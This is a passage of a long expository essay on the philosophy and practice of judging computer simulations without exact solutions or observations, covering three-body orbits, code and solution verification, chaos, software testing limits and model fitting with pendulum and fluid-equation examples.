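# Whether computer simulations are reliable where there is no exact solution and no prior experience

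## What a simulation is, and which checks can be missing

A computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step and approximately, how a mathematical or rule-based model behaves. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using the method just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and it has since spread to astrophysics, engineering, climate science, economics and medicine. The target system is the part of the world that users want to learn about, such as a star cluster or a storm. The program runs a model of the target system, and users hope that the model behaves enough like the system itself.

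Users can often check a simulation's results. Some equations have an analytic solution, an exact formula that solves them, which users can compare with the computed numbers. Some target systems have been measured under the conditions of interest. But scientists also run simulations where they have neither an analytic solution nor such measurements, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1990s about what reason anyone has to believe those results.

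### From equations to numbers

Gravity gives a clean example. Newton's laws fix the acceleration of each body from the masses and positions of all the others. For body $j$ in a group of $n$, the equation (as in LibreTexts' *The Three-Body Problem*, apart from a mass that cancels) is

$$\ddot{\mathbf q}_j = G\sum_{k\neq j} m_k\,\frac{\mathbf q_k-\mathbf q_j}{|\mathbf q_k-\mathbf q_j|^3}$$

where $\mathbf q_j$ is the position of body $j$, the two dots stand for acceleration, $m_k$ is the mass of body $k$ and $G$ is the gravitational constant.

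With two bodies, mathematicians can solve this exactly. The relative motion is the same as that of one particle around a fixed centre, and the conservation of energy and angular momentum then leaves only a few possible shapes of orbit. For a pair that stays together the shape is an ellipse:

$$r(\theta)=\frac{a(1-e^2)}{1+e\cos\theta}$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the bodies, $\theta$ is the angle from their closest approach, $a$ is the size of the ellipse, and $e$ is its elongation. The formula holds however many orbits the bodies have completed.

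The method fails for three bodies. Their state takes eighteen numbers to describe (three for position and three for velocity, for each body), and the laws of motion supply only ten conserved quantities to simplify the problem. The mathematicians Heinrich Bruns and Henri Poincaré showed that no others of the relevant kinds exist (*Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography*, 2026). According to Kol's *The simplest complexity* (2025), the only exact formulas so far are for Euler's arrangement, in which the three bodies stay on a rotating line, and Lagrange's, in which they form a rotating equilateral triangle. Karl Sundman found an infinite series that represents the general motion, but Yeomans, in *Exposition of Sundman's Regularization of the Three Body Problem*, found that it converges extremely slowly, so nobody can get numbers out of it in practice. "No analytic solution"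 therefore usually means that there is no usable formula, not that there is no solution.

So a computer does the work, after discretisation: the programmer replaces continuous time (and in other problems continuous space) with small finite steps. In the simplest scheme, which goes back to Euler, a step of length $\Delta t$ looks like this:

$$\mathbf q_j(t+\Delta t)\approx \mathbf q_j(t)+\mathbf v_j(t)\,\Delta t,\qquad \mathbf v_j(t+\Delta t)\approx \mathbf v_j(t)+\ddot{\mathbf q}_j(t)\,\Delta t$$

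The program computes the accelerations from the bodies' current positions, moves every body a little, and repeats this until the end time. Every step is slightly wrong because the scheme treats velocity and acceleration as constant, when they change during the step.

Better schemes correct for part of this error and shorten the steps where the motion turns sharply. The American Mathematical Society's *Celestial Mechanics on a Graphing Calculator* presents such stepping as the way to predict the paths of space probes. In one of its examples, a program with adjustable steps traced an orbit in 119 steps, while using the smallest of those steps throughout would have required more than 5,000. On a more elongated orbit, the same error tolerance produced a wrong path, and a tolerance ten times tighter corrected it. The mistake is easy to see with one planet and one sun, because the path should be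 an ellipse, but with three bodies there is in general no known curve to check the result against. Small errors may also grow exponentially, and Kol points out that doubling the precision of the starting data then extends the prediction time by only a fixed amount.

### A narrow definition and a wide one

Humphreys (1990), in *Computer simulations*, defined a simulation as any "computer-implemented method for exploring the properties of mathematical models" that analytic methods cannot handle. The definition became something of a standard, although Durán (2019), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, reports that Humphreys offered it only as a working definition and later changed it under criticism. One complaint was that it leaves out time, even though a simulation imitates a process as it unfolds. It also excludes simulations that people run when a formula is available.

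The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss distinguish a wider sense of the word, which includes building, using and justifying the model as well as solving its equations. Durán describes a simulation, by the physicists M. M. Woolfson and G. J. Pert, of a moon about the size of Neptune's Triton orbiting a planet about as heavy as Jupiter. As the planet's tides stretch and squeeze the moon, it loses energy and its orbit becomes rounder. The program represents the moon as three equal masses with springs between them, and covers 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours, starting with steps of 10 seconds. The difference between the two senses matters for reliability because solving the equations accurately cannot show whether this simplified moon is good enough for the purpose. Choosing the simplification and defending it are part of the simulation in the wide sense, but in the narrow sense the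 choice is made before the simulation starts.

### Four checks that can be missing

A simulation of three stars can't be checked against an exact solution. Everyone running one trusts Newton's laws at ordinary speeds and distances, but it is uncertain whether the computed numbers are close to what those laws imply.

In other cases, nobody has observed the target system in the relevant conditions. In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, Hamming (1997), who ran simulations at Los Alamos and Bell Telephone Laboratories, discusses a simulator for training pilots to land on Mars. Physicists understand the mechanics of the descent well enough, but nobody has made the landing, so nobody can compare how the simulator feels with how a real landing feels. Hamming adds that a simulator on Earth cannot reproduce the lower gravity for long.

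Sometimes there is no established theory to put into the program. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling set out squares of two colours on a chessboard and gave each a preference for neighbours of its own colour. After several rounds even mild preferences produced a fully segregated board. We can easily confirm that the squares followed the rule, but we have no theory nearly as well established as Newton's to show that households follow it.

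A particular program may also have no track record, even if the theory behind it is old. Hamming once programmed a Navy interception problem with 28 simultaneous differential equations, and refused to run it until the friend who had brought him the problem went through the code with him. The friend noticed that Hamming was capping certain values at the end of the calculation, as one would for a voltage, but these values stood for the movement of fins and had to be capped at every step. Each man had been sure of his own reading of the same symbols. Hamming thought that live tests with aircraft would probably not have revealed the mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado similarly argues that large simulations have new parts or combine parts in new ways, and are to that extent untested.

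These gaps can occur together. When people asked Hamming for ecological simulations, he asked them for the mathematical rule behind every interaction (such as how much a tree grows for a given amount of rain), the constants, and real data to compare with some trial runs. They had none of these and went to someone else. Anyone who accepted the job would have had no theory or data, and very likely a new program and no exact solution.

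Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, thinks the user cannot make up for these missing checks by auditing the computation step by step. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether its result deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if human nature, or the nature of whoever is checking, makes it impossible to know all of this. Humphreys holds that most computational science is essentially opaque, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to retrace in practice. In the three-body case, a patient student could check the arithmetic in any single step, but there are too many steps to check them all.

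### What "reliable" means here

Reliability is a simulation's tendency to give results that are accurate enough for a stated purpose over a stated range of conditions. The three-body problem shows why both qualifications matter. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2014), in *On the Reliability of N-body Simulations*, simulated encounters in which three stars swing around one another until one escapes and the other two remain as a pair. They ran each encounter with a conventional program and again with Brutus, their own program, which can carry as many digits as the user wants. They raised the precision in Brutus until the leading decimal places stopped changing. On average, at least half of the conventional runs diverged so far from the Brutus solution that the two were no longer comparable in detail. A conventional run is therefore not a reliable way to predict what three particular stars will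 do.

Yet the errors of the diverged runs scattered evenly around zero, and the statistics of the whole collection were correct. *On the minimal accuracy required for simulating self-gravitating systems* (2014) compares 10,000 starting configurations and likewise finds the two sets of outcomes statistically indistinguishable. The same program can therefore be reliable for the statistics of many runs even though it is unreliable for a single run. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart consider the statistics reliable only if the steps are short enough, and only after discarding runs in which the total energy, which should stay constant, had changed by more than 10%. Their conclusion is about three bodies and may not hold for a cluster of thousands.

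Hamming's Mars trainer is another example of why a simulation's purpose matters. One method of calculation gets the craft's position right but introduces small jumps in acceleration, which the pilot would feel. Another gets the feel right but lets the position drift a bit, which the pilot can correct by steering. Asking which method is more accurate makes no sense until someone has said what the trainer is for.

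Reliability is also different from the truth of a single result. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the place that Urbain Le Verrier had calculated. According to *An introduction to the classical three-body problem* (2019), both Le Verrier and his rival John Couch Adams based their calculations on incorrect assumptions about the planet and were extremely lucky. Le Verrier's predicted position was close to correct, but his method would not have deserved the same confidence in a search for another planet.

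Users' trust in a simulation and its usefulness do not establish that it is reliable either. At a dinner in Pasadena, a man responsible for the reliability of early space flight simulations told Hamming that no flight went up without a reliability figure of something like 99.44%. Hamming objected that there had been only about eight shots, with one clear failure, and that a ground test had killed the astronauts. When pressed, the man admitted that the figure described the simulation and not the flight. Hamming concluded that the director who approved the launches had never understood the difference. Hamming himself once built a simulated tennis game to entertain visitors at an open house. It served that purpose, although he had tuned the bounce and air drag to a physicist's taste, without any measurements.

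People confuse these things when asked whether a simulation is reliable. Hamming complained that they often answer by describing how much manpower went into it, how large and fast the computer is and how important the problem is, all of which he called "completely irrelevant to the question that was asked". The computer's speed has some relevance, since a faster machine allows smaller steps, but somebody still has to show that the steps are small enough. Everything on Hamming's list could be true of a program that was badly wrong. He preferred to ask, "Why should anyone believe the simulation is relevant?" He meant this to cover the accuracy of both the model and the computation.

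The best answers to check a simulation against tend to be unavailable when they are most needed. Durán quotes two early writers, Daniel Teichroew and John Lubin, who in 1966 called simulation "a technique of last resort". Anyone who follows that advice simulates only when there is no formula to compare the output with. Observations may be lacking too, because researchers often turn to simulation when data are sparse and an experiment would be impractical, unethical or impossible. Weather forecasting is one exception, since forecasters find out the next day whether a run was right.

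Some reasons to believe a simulation still remain. Users can shrink the steps and check whether the answer converges. Experiments may test parts of the model when nobody can test the whole, and the model may fit the available data once its parameters are adjusted. The equations may come from a well-supported theory, the numerical techniques may have worked on other problems, and models with different assumptions may agree. On the pragmatic view, trust rests on success in practice and on the skill of the people who build and use simulations. Other philosophers argue that we are entitled to trust a simulation by default, much as we trust testimony. Others argue that we are justified in believing the results of a process that is mostly right, even if nobody can see how it works.

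## Checking the mathematics without an exact solution

Verification means checking that a program's output is close to the true solution of the model's equations. Engineers distinguish it from validation, which means checking whether those equations represent the target system well enough, although philosophers dispute whether anyone can separate the two in practice. Verification requires no observations of the target system, but it is difficult when nobody has the true solution to compare with the output.

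Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, distinguishes code verification, which looks for mistakes in the program and its method of calculation, from solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular result. A user can more or less finish checking the code for a given set of program options, but must repeat the error estimate for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones, as simulations of untested conditions normally do. Numerical error can have serious consequences. The concrete offshore platform Sleipner sank during a ballast test in August 1991, and Babuska (2006) attributes this to an inaccurate analysis by the finite-element method, a standard way of computing stresses.

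### Checking the code

The obvious test is to run the program on a special case with a known answer. If the user of a three-body program sets one mass to zero, the other two bodies should follow Kepler's ellipses. This tests the time-stepping and part of the force calculation, but it would not reveal a mistake in how the third body pulls on the others.

Roy gives a similar example from fluid flow. When fluid fills the gap between two parallel plates and one plate slides, an exact formula gives the fluid's speed, which rises in a straight line across the gap. But viscosity enters the equations through the second derivative of the speed, which is zero for a straight line, so a program with the wrong size of viscosity term could still match the formula. Comparing two programs is also risky, since they may share an algorithm and its faults.

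Manufactured solutions avoid the shortage of exact answers. The tester chooses an answer first and then works out which equations it satisfies. Take the equation for heat spreading along a rod, where $T$ is temperature, $x$ is position, $t$ is time and $\alpha$ measures how easily heat spreads:

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t}-\alpha\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2}=0$$

Suppose the tester picks $T=2+\sin x\cos t$. This does not solve the equation, because substituting it into the left-hand side gives $\sin x\,(\alpha\cos t-\sin t)$ instead of zero. So the tester puts that expression on the right-hand side, as if something were heating and cooling the rod:

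$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t}-\alpha\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2}=\sin x\,(\alpha\cos t-\sin t)$$

The chosen $T$ solves the modified equation exactly, and it also supplies the starting temperatures and the temperatures at the ends of the rod. The tester runs the program on the modified equation and checks whether it returns $2+\sin x\cos t$. It doesn't matter that no real rod behaves like this, since the test is purely mathematical.

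The program's output will never match the formula exactly, so the tester has to decide how much error to accept. Wu and Mitchell, in *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, complain that people generally test numerical programs by hand against vaguely defined thresholds. The rate at which the error shrinks as the grid gets finer is a sharper criterion. If $h$ is the grid spacing, the error of a sound method is roughly $g h^p$ for small $h$, where $g$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of accuracy. The tester can work out the expected $p$ from the method's algebra before running the program.

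Euler's scheme is first order ($p=1$). Halving the step cuts the error of each step to about a quarter, but the program takes twice as many steps, so the total error halves. For the simplest heat-equation scheme, Roy derives first order in time and second order in space. A tester who halves the spacing and quarters the time step should see the error fall fourfold. If the programmer typed the wrong coefficient for $\alpha$, the program converges to the wrong function and the error stops shrinking.

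Roy describes a test of this kind on two programs for gas flow, both designed to be second-order. The testers manufactured a smooth frictionless flow and ran it on five grids, from 9×9 to 129×129 points. One program's error fell at the second-order rate. The other's seemed to fall slightly faster, and Roy thinks finer grids would show whether it really does.

According to *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. The report's blind tests show that it misses bugs that only slow the program down and bugs whose effect shrinks as fast as the ordinary error. The method also relies on smooth solutions, and in 2004 Roy considered its use on shock waves an open research problem.

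The tester must also start from the right equations. If Hamming had manufactured a solution from the misread equations, which put the fin limits in the wrong place, the interception program could have passed the test.

### Estimating the error in a particular result

Once the code has passed, the user turns to the real problem, which has no answer chosen in advance. Computers round numbers, so three times one third may come out as 0.9999999, and many methods improve a guess repeatedly but stop before it is exact. Roy advises keeping each of these errors at least a hundred times smaller than the discretisation error when measuring the order of accuracy. The user can then estimate the discretisation error by running the same problem on three grids.

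Let $f_1$ be the result on the finest grid, with spacing $h$, and let $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the results with spacings $rh$ and $r^2h$. If the error is $gh^p$ and $f^*$ is the unknown exact value, then

$$f_1=f^*+gh^p,\qquad f_2=f^*+gr^ph^p,\qquad f_3=f^*+gr^{2p}h^p$$

Subtracting neighbouring equations removes $f^*$, and dividing one difference by the other removes $g$ and $h$. That leaves $(f_3-f_2)/(f_2-f_1)=r^p$, and hence

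$$p=\frac{\ln\!\left[(f_3-f_2)/(f_2-f_1)\right]}{\ln r},\qquad f^*\approx f_1+\frac{f_1-f_2}{r^p-1}$$

The first formula gives the observed order of accuracy. The second, known as Richardson extrapolation, estimates the result on an infinitely fine grid.

Suppose a program gives 0.9600 on a coarse grid, 0.9900 with half the spacing and 0.9975 with a quarter of it. The differences $f_3-f_2$ and $f_2-f_1$ are −0.0300 and −0.0075, and their ratio is 4. Since $r=2$, this gives $p=\ln 4/\ln 2=2$. The extrapolated value is $0.9975+0.0075/3=1.0000$, so the estimated error on the finest grid, obtained without an exact solution, is 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent.

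The extrapolated value of 1.0000 is weak evidence on its own, because three equations with three unknowns ($f^*$, $g$ and $p$) will produce a limit from any three results that move in one direction by shrinking amounts. If the method is second-order, the match between the observed and expected orders is stronger evidence. A fourth grid, with the spacing halved again, would be a better test. It should give about 0.9994, and a result of 1.02 would be a reason to distrust the extrapolation.

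The calculation assumes that the grids are fine enough for the leading error term, $gh^p$, to be much larger than the rest. Engineers call this the asymptotic range. Outside it, the extrapolation can be badly wrong. If a flow contains a layer much thinner than the finest grid cells, the results from all three grids may omit the layer and converge to the solution for a flow without it. A similar concern applies to dark-matter simulations that passed convergence tests.

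*Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial on a NASA website, works through a real case, the pressure recovered in a supersonic inlet. Three grids, from coarse to fine, gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. From these results, the observed order of convergence is 1.786 and the extrapolated value is 0.97130. The tutorial attributes the shortfall from the method's theoretical order of 2 to factors such as uneven grids, shocks and turbulence modelling.

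The tutorial then checks that the grids are in the asymptotic range by comparing the error estimates for the two pairs of grids, and gets a ratio of 1.002, where 1 would be perfect. But this check could hardly have failed, because the tutorial computed $p$ from the same three results. The ratio therefore simplifies to $f_1/f_2$, which is close to 1 whenever the results from the two finest grids roughly agree. Comparing 1.786 with 2 is more informative.

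Reaching the asymptotic range can take a lot of computation. Lockard, of NASA, cites a 1998 review which found that steady viscous flows often need grids fine enough to reduce errors to as little as 0.1% before the expected order of accuracy appears. In such cases, a user can confirm that the error estimate is trustworthy only when the error is already tiny. In three dimensions plus time, halving the grid spacing and the time step takes about sixteen times as much calculation, so the grid needed to check a large simulation may require more computing power than is available.

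Users who can't get that far sometimes report the percentage difference between two grids as if it were the error. Roy shows why this misleads. A 5% difference implies an error of about 0.7% with a third-order method and half the grid spacing, but about 9% with a first-order method and a spacing 1.5 times smaller.

Even a proper estimate is as likely to be too small as not, so engineers multiply it by a safety factor. Roy reports a recommended factor of 3 for estimates from two grids, and 1.25 for estimates from three grids whose observed order matches the expected one. In the example above, a factor of 1.25 turns the 0.25% estimate into a band of about 0.31%. Two studies of fluid-flow problems found that 1.25 worked well, though people still disagree about which factor gives 95% confidence. Roy warns that no factor is sure to be large enough far outside the asymptotic range.

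### Chaotic systems

Grid refinement relies on the results settling down as the grid gets finer. In a chaotic system, the details of a long trajectory never settle down in practice, because tiny errors grow exponentially. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, illustrate this with a program of a few lines. It starts with a number $x$, repeatedly replaces it with $\lambda(1-x^2)-1$, then reports whether $x$ is below 0.5. Every step is deterministic, yet they conclude that nobody can show that the output is correct, because the computer has to round.

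With $\lambda=2$ the rule is $x\to 1-2x^2$, and an error doubles at each step on average. A computer working with the usual sixteen or so digits has no correct digits left after about fifty steps. But mathematicians can show that, from almost every starting value between −1 and 1, $x$ is below 0.5 for exactly two thirds of the time in the long run. A program that runs for a million steps will normally get very close to two thirds, even though nearly all of its individual values are wrong. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart found the same pattern in their three-star encounters.

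However, a computed sequence doesn't always have the right statistics. Under the rule "double $x$ and drop the whole-number part", the true sequence spreads evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 for almost every starting value in it. On an ordinary computer, $x$ reaches 0 after some fifty steps and stays there, because the computer stores $x$ as a limited string of binary digits and every doubling removes one.

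The computer makes no rounding error in any step of this example. The computed path is a true path, but it belongs to a very atypical starting value. The usual mathematical defence of chaotic simulations relies on "shadowing" theorems, which prove for certain strongly chaotic systems that some true path stays close to the computed one. That is reassuring only if the true path is typical. Also, many systems of scientific interest do not meet the theorems' conditions, or nobody has shown that they do.

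Users can still refine the grid and compare averages instead of paths. They can also check whether the averages change with the starting values, the number of digits or the stepping method. An average over a limited number of runs has its own sampling error, and making that error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many independent runs. Until the sampling error is well below the difference between the averages on different grids, the formula for $p$ mostly measures noise.

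### Can anyone test enough of a program?

These methods assume that the program does on the real problem what it did in the tests. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, think that scientists can't generally know this. To find out how often a thermometer is wrong, someone can take about a hundred readings and apply ordinary statistics, which treats the errors as random variables. They argue that software errors aren't guaranteed to behave this way, because programs contain many conditional instructions, such as "if the mass is below 10, skip to line 100". Without that guarantee, they say, the only known way to find out how a program's errors are distributed is to test every path through it.

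Each two-way branch doubles the number of paths through a program, so 100 independent branches give $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$ paths. Symons and Horner estimate that an average program has one branch every ten lines, so a program with 100 branches would have only about 1,000 lines. Most scientific programs have more than 50,000. Testing every path in the 1,000-line program at one per second would take about $10^{13}$ times the lifetime of the universe. Symons and Horner put the practical limit for testing every path at around 300 lines, which they count as roughly $10^8$ paths, although thirty branches give about $10^9$.

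They also cite evidence that these errors occur in practice. A 1997 study by Les Hatton examined about fifteen large scientific programs and found that the programs' results had at most one significant digit. Horner found that nbody6, a widely used program for simulating star clusters, mixes number formats in about 10,000 places in some 30,000 lines of code, and that removing the mixing changes its results.

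The claim about sampling is too strong. A tester can draw inputs at random from the conditions in which people will use the program and record whether each run is correct. If 3,000 such runs are all correct, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.1%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of paths, just as a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. The sample that Symons and Horner calculate, which grows exponentially with the number of paths, is the one needed to learn how errors are distributed over all the paths. Most users only want the failure rate. As Ladkin and colleagues point out, a process can be deterministic and still uncertain to its users, and many computer scientists have spent their careers on the statistics of software failure. *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software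 Intensive Systems* (Poore and Trammell, 1999) is an early example of such work from defence.

But the statistical reply is weakest where conditions are untested. It requires knowing the right answer to each of the 3,000 runs, and the runs have to come from the conditions of interest. Runs on ordinary weather provide little evidence of how the program behaves in an atmosphere twice as dense. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, make a related objection to judging software by its record in use, because the statistics cover only the behaviour that people happened to observe.

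Horner and Symons themselves report that four decades of studies agree well on the average rate of errors in programs. Hatton compared about twenty years of recorded defects in the NAG Fortran library, a collection of numerical routines, with a standard measure of how much each routine branches, and found no significant correlation. The measure counts only independent paths, not all possible ones, and the records include only the defects that somebody found. Still, the result suggests that more branching doesn't simply mean more mistakes. A user can estimate from average rates roughly how many bugs to expect, but not whether any of them will affect a particular run.

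It is also unnecessary to test every path. Paths multiply because branches can combine freely, but a combination needs its own test only if the branches affect one another. Suppose a programmer divides the 100 branches among ten modules with ten branches each. Each module has 1,024 paths, so there are 10,240 in total, which a computer can test quickly. This works if the modules pass each other only a few quantities and the programmer checks those as well. Symons and Horner reply that some software can't be divided this way. In a large climate simulator, what happens at one moment depends on the whole history of the run.

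A formal proof can cover all the paths without running any of them. The prover states a condition that should hold before a piece of code and another that should hold after it. For a two-way branch, the prover shows that both alternatives lead to the same "after" condition, so the proof for the next piece can start from that condition whichever alternative the program took. A hundred branches in a row then need about 200 short arguments instead of $10^{30}$ tests.

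Finding suitable conditions can take ingenuity, and Symons and Horner say that early versions of the approach scaled badly. They also say that model checking, a related automated method, has verified hardware circuits with at least $10^{50}$ states. In 2019 they proved that no method can verify every program against every specification in finite time. In their proof, verification requires checking infinitely many structures that satisfy the rules of arithmetic, including some with extra, non-standard numbers. They see no reason in principle why a specification must exclude these structures, but someone computing orbits can safely ignore them. The theorem also applies only to methods that must work for all programs, so it doesn't show that a particular program can't be checked.

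A proof does not show that the specification is right or that the machine works correctly. Hamming's misreading of the fins, for example, could have been written into a specification. Imbert's *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations* (2019) lists other ways a computation can fail, including physical interference that flips a single bit and algorithms that do not suit the parallel computers they run on.

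Any one run also follows only one path. Someone simulating a new kind of star cluster needs only that path to be right for this result, not the other $10^{30}$. Software tools can record which parts of the code a run uses, so the user can see whether it entered a part that no test reached. If it did, the user can write tests for that part, ideally with manufactured solutions that switch on the same options. A mistake could still appear only when several tested parts combine, but this is a much smaller problem than the one Symons and Horner began with. Their comparison with an airbag controller that nobody has tested above 300 miles per hour is a fair warning. But saying "we know nothing" about its behaviour there goes too far if the same simple, proven code handles all speeds.

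Even the two critics recommend better engineering. Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, examined the public files of the Imperial College London covid-19 simulator, whose results strongly influenced British policy in spring 2020. They found that it did not meet the standards that industry and government apply to safety-critical software, such as aircraft controls, and argued that epidemiological simulators should meet them. They did not assess the epidemiology. A program that does not meet these standards may still give correct results, but its users have less reason to trust those results.

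### How far the mathematical doubts can be removed

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frigg and Reiss regard the correctness of a simulation's solution as a mathematical question outside the epistemology of science. The question is mathematical, but that does not mean anyone can answer it, and how much doubt remains varies a lot from case to case.

Schelling's chessboard model consists of separate squares and separate rounds from the start, so it has no discretisation error, and a second programmer can check the code by rewriting the rules in an afternoon. When simulating three stars over a short time, using more digits and shorter time steps can make the numerical error as small as anyone wants. Over a long time, the simulation can't reliably predict the individual paths, but users can still have good grounds for trusting the statistics.

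Turbulent flow is much harder. If the user lacks the computing power for grids in the asymptotic range, the error estimate is unreliable, and more extreme conditions can make this worse by producing thinner layers and sharper shocks. A grid that was fine enough for every flow measured so far may be too coarse for the new one. The user can check for this without any observations by refining the grid under the new conditions, and more computing power or a better algorithm could remove the doubt. But testing can't reduce the probability of coding mistakes to zero. Manufactured solutions, modular design and proof can make it low, and they can also be used before anyone has observed the target system.

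## Checking the model where there are no observations

A program can solve a model's equations almost perfectly and still give a useless answer, because the equations may describe the target system badly. Users normally check for this by comparing the program's output with measurements, which is called validation. When the conditions of interest have never been observed, users only have measurements from other conditions, so they have to judge whether agreement there carries over.

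### A formula that works at ten degrees

A pendulum shows how badly this can go. Picture a weight on the end of a light, stiff rod of length $L$, swinging without friction. If $\theta$ is the rod's angle from the vertical and $g$ is the strength of gravity, the weight obeys

$$\ddot\theta=-\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta$$

For small angles, measured in radians, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$. Putting $\theta$ in its place gives an equation that any physics student can solve, and the period (the time for one full swing there and back) comes out as $T_0=2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$. The size of the swing does not appear in this formula, although the true period depends on it. For a pendulum released from an angle $\theta_0$, the true period is

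$$T=T_0\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\varphi}{\sqrt{1-\sin^2(\theta_0/2)\,\sin^2\varphi}}$$

For a rod one metre long, the two compare as follows.

| Release angle | Small-angle formula | True period | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.006 s | 2.010 s | 0.2% too short |
| 90° | 2.006 s | 2.368 s | 15% too short |
| 170° | 2.006 s | 4.89 s | 59% too short |

Suppose that nobody knew the exact answer, and that people had only ever timed pendulum swings of up to 10°. The formula's error at 10° is four thousandths of a second, too small to notice with a hand-held stopwatch. Every measurement would agree with the formula, however many people made in that range. But at 170° the formula would still give less than half the true period.

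Refining the grid would not have revealed the error, because a program that solves the simplified equation converges to 2.006 seconds at every angle. More precise timing would have helped. An electronic timer shows that the period exceeds the formula's value by 0.012% at 2.5°, 0.048% at 5° and 0.19% at 10°, so the excess grows fourfold when the angle doubles. Extending that pattern to 90° gives 2.32 seconds, only 2% too low. At 170° it gives 3.11 seconds, which is still far too low but shows that something is wrong with 2.006. A trend in the errors can therefore be a useful warning even when the errors are too small to matter.

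Knowing how the formula was derived provides a second warning, because the derivation replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. This overstates the pull back towards the vertical by half a percent at 10°, by 57% at 90°, and by a factor of 17 at 170°. Calculating these errors requires no observations. A rod balanced exactly upright would stay there, so the period must also grow without limit as the release angle approaches 180°.

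Neither warning covers everything. If the weight hangs from a string instead of a rod, the string goes slack when someone releases the weight from above 90°, and the weight falls instead of following the circle. Both equations leave this out, and observing swings below 90° would not reveal it, so the user has to think of it.

### How fitting extends a model and hides its faults

A user who discovers the 15% error at 90° can remove it by entering a length of 1.39 metres instead of 1. The formula then gives the correct period at 90°, but the period it gives is 18% too long at 10° and still less than half the true value at 170°. Measuring the pendulum would reveal the false length, but many simulations have adjustable parameters that nobody can measure directly.

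An engineer and a philosopher, Hasse and Lenhard, in *Boon and Bane*, studied such parameters in a field with a very solid theory, the equations that relate a fluid's pressure $p$, temperature $T$ and volume per mole $v$. The simplest is the ideal gas law, $pv=RT$. Its constant $R$ has the same value for every substance, and the law holds for all of them if the gas is thin enough. In a denser fluid the forces between molecules matter, and these differ from one substance to another. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals allowed for them with two extra numbers:

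$$p=\frac{RT}{v-b}-\frac{a}{v^2}$$

In van der Waals' equation, $a$ represents the attraction between molecules and $b$ their repulsion at close range. With few exceptions, nobody can yet calculate the properties of a real fluid from first principles, so engineers fit $a$ and $b$ to measurements. The ideal gas law describes only gases, but van der Waals' equation also covers liquids, boiling, and the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and gas become indistinguishable.

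Argon's critical point is at about 150.7 kelvin and 4.86 megapascals, and an engineer can choose $a$ and $b$ so that the equation reproduces both numbers exactly. That agreement is no evidence for the equation, because the engineer adjusted two free numbers to match two measurements. The equation also implies that the volume per mole at this point is $3b$, or about 97 cubic centimetres. The engineer did not fit this volume, and it is almost 30% above the measured value of about 75.

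Engineers can shrink an error like this by adding parameters. Hasse and Lenhard count more than 400 variants of van der Waals' equation, and some modern equations for fluids have 30 or more adjustable parameters. They argue that fitting hides a model's flaws without removing them. Their best example is the "mixing rule" engineers use to combine the parameters of pure fluids when they model a mixture. Logically, a rule should give the same result for pure water as for a mixture of two liquids that are both water. Some rules fail this test but still match measurements well after fitting.

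The names of the parameters can mislead as well. The parameter $b$ is related to repulsion, but its fitted value changes with the choice of data, so it isn't a measurement of repulsion. Some models of liquids place the molecules on a fixed lattice, as in a crystal, and their fitted "interaction energies" have no physical meaning. But sometimes a fitted number matches information that the modeller did not use, which Hasse and Lenhard regard as a clear sign that the model has captured something real.

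Too many parameters also make a model fit the noise in its data, which statisticians call overfitting. In *The perils of tweaking*, Epstein and Forber (2013) name this as one of two main risks when modellers adjust a simulation of many small interacting parts until its large-scale behaviour matches observation. The other risk is that the small parts no longer seriously represent what drives the system. Epstein and Forber still think this kind of adjustment can work.

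The pendulum shows how large the first risk can be. Suppose someone times the one-metre pendulum at 5°, 10° and 15°, is wrong by a thousandth of a second each time, and fits the curve $A+B\theta+C\theta^2$ to the three results. If the timings are too high, too low and too high, the curve predicts a period of 2.83 seconds at 90°. If the errors are reversed, it predicts 1.81 seconds. The true period is 2.37 seconds, though both curves fit their data perfectly.

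A little theory greatly improves the predictions. A pendulum released on the left takes as long as one released on the right, so the model should not include the term $B\theta$, which changes sign with the angle. Without that term, the best fits to the same faulty timings predict 2.33 and 2.30 seconds. This supports Hasse and Lenhard's view that how far a fitted model can be extrapolated depends mostly on the quality of the theory behind it, and that there is no general way to measure what counts as far. They also propose a useful minimum standard, which is that a physical model should never need more adjustable parameters than a purely mathematical curve that fits equally well. If it does, the physics is presumably contributing nothing.

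### Moving a fitted model to a new use

Molecular simulations work much like the three-star program, with anything from a few hundred to many millions of particles in place of the stars. For argon, the usual starting point is the Lennard-Jones formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance $r$:

$$V(r)=4\varepsilon\left[\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^{12}-\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^{6}\right]$$

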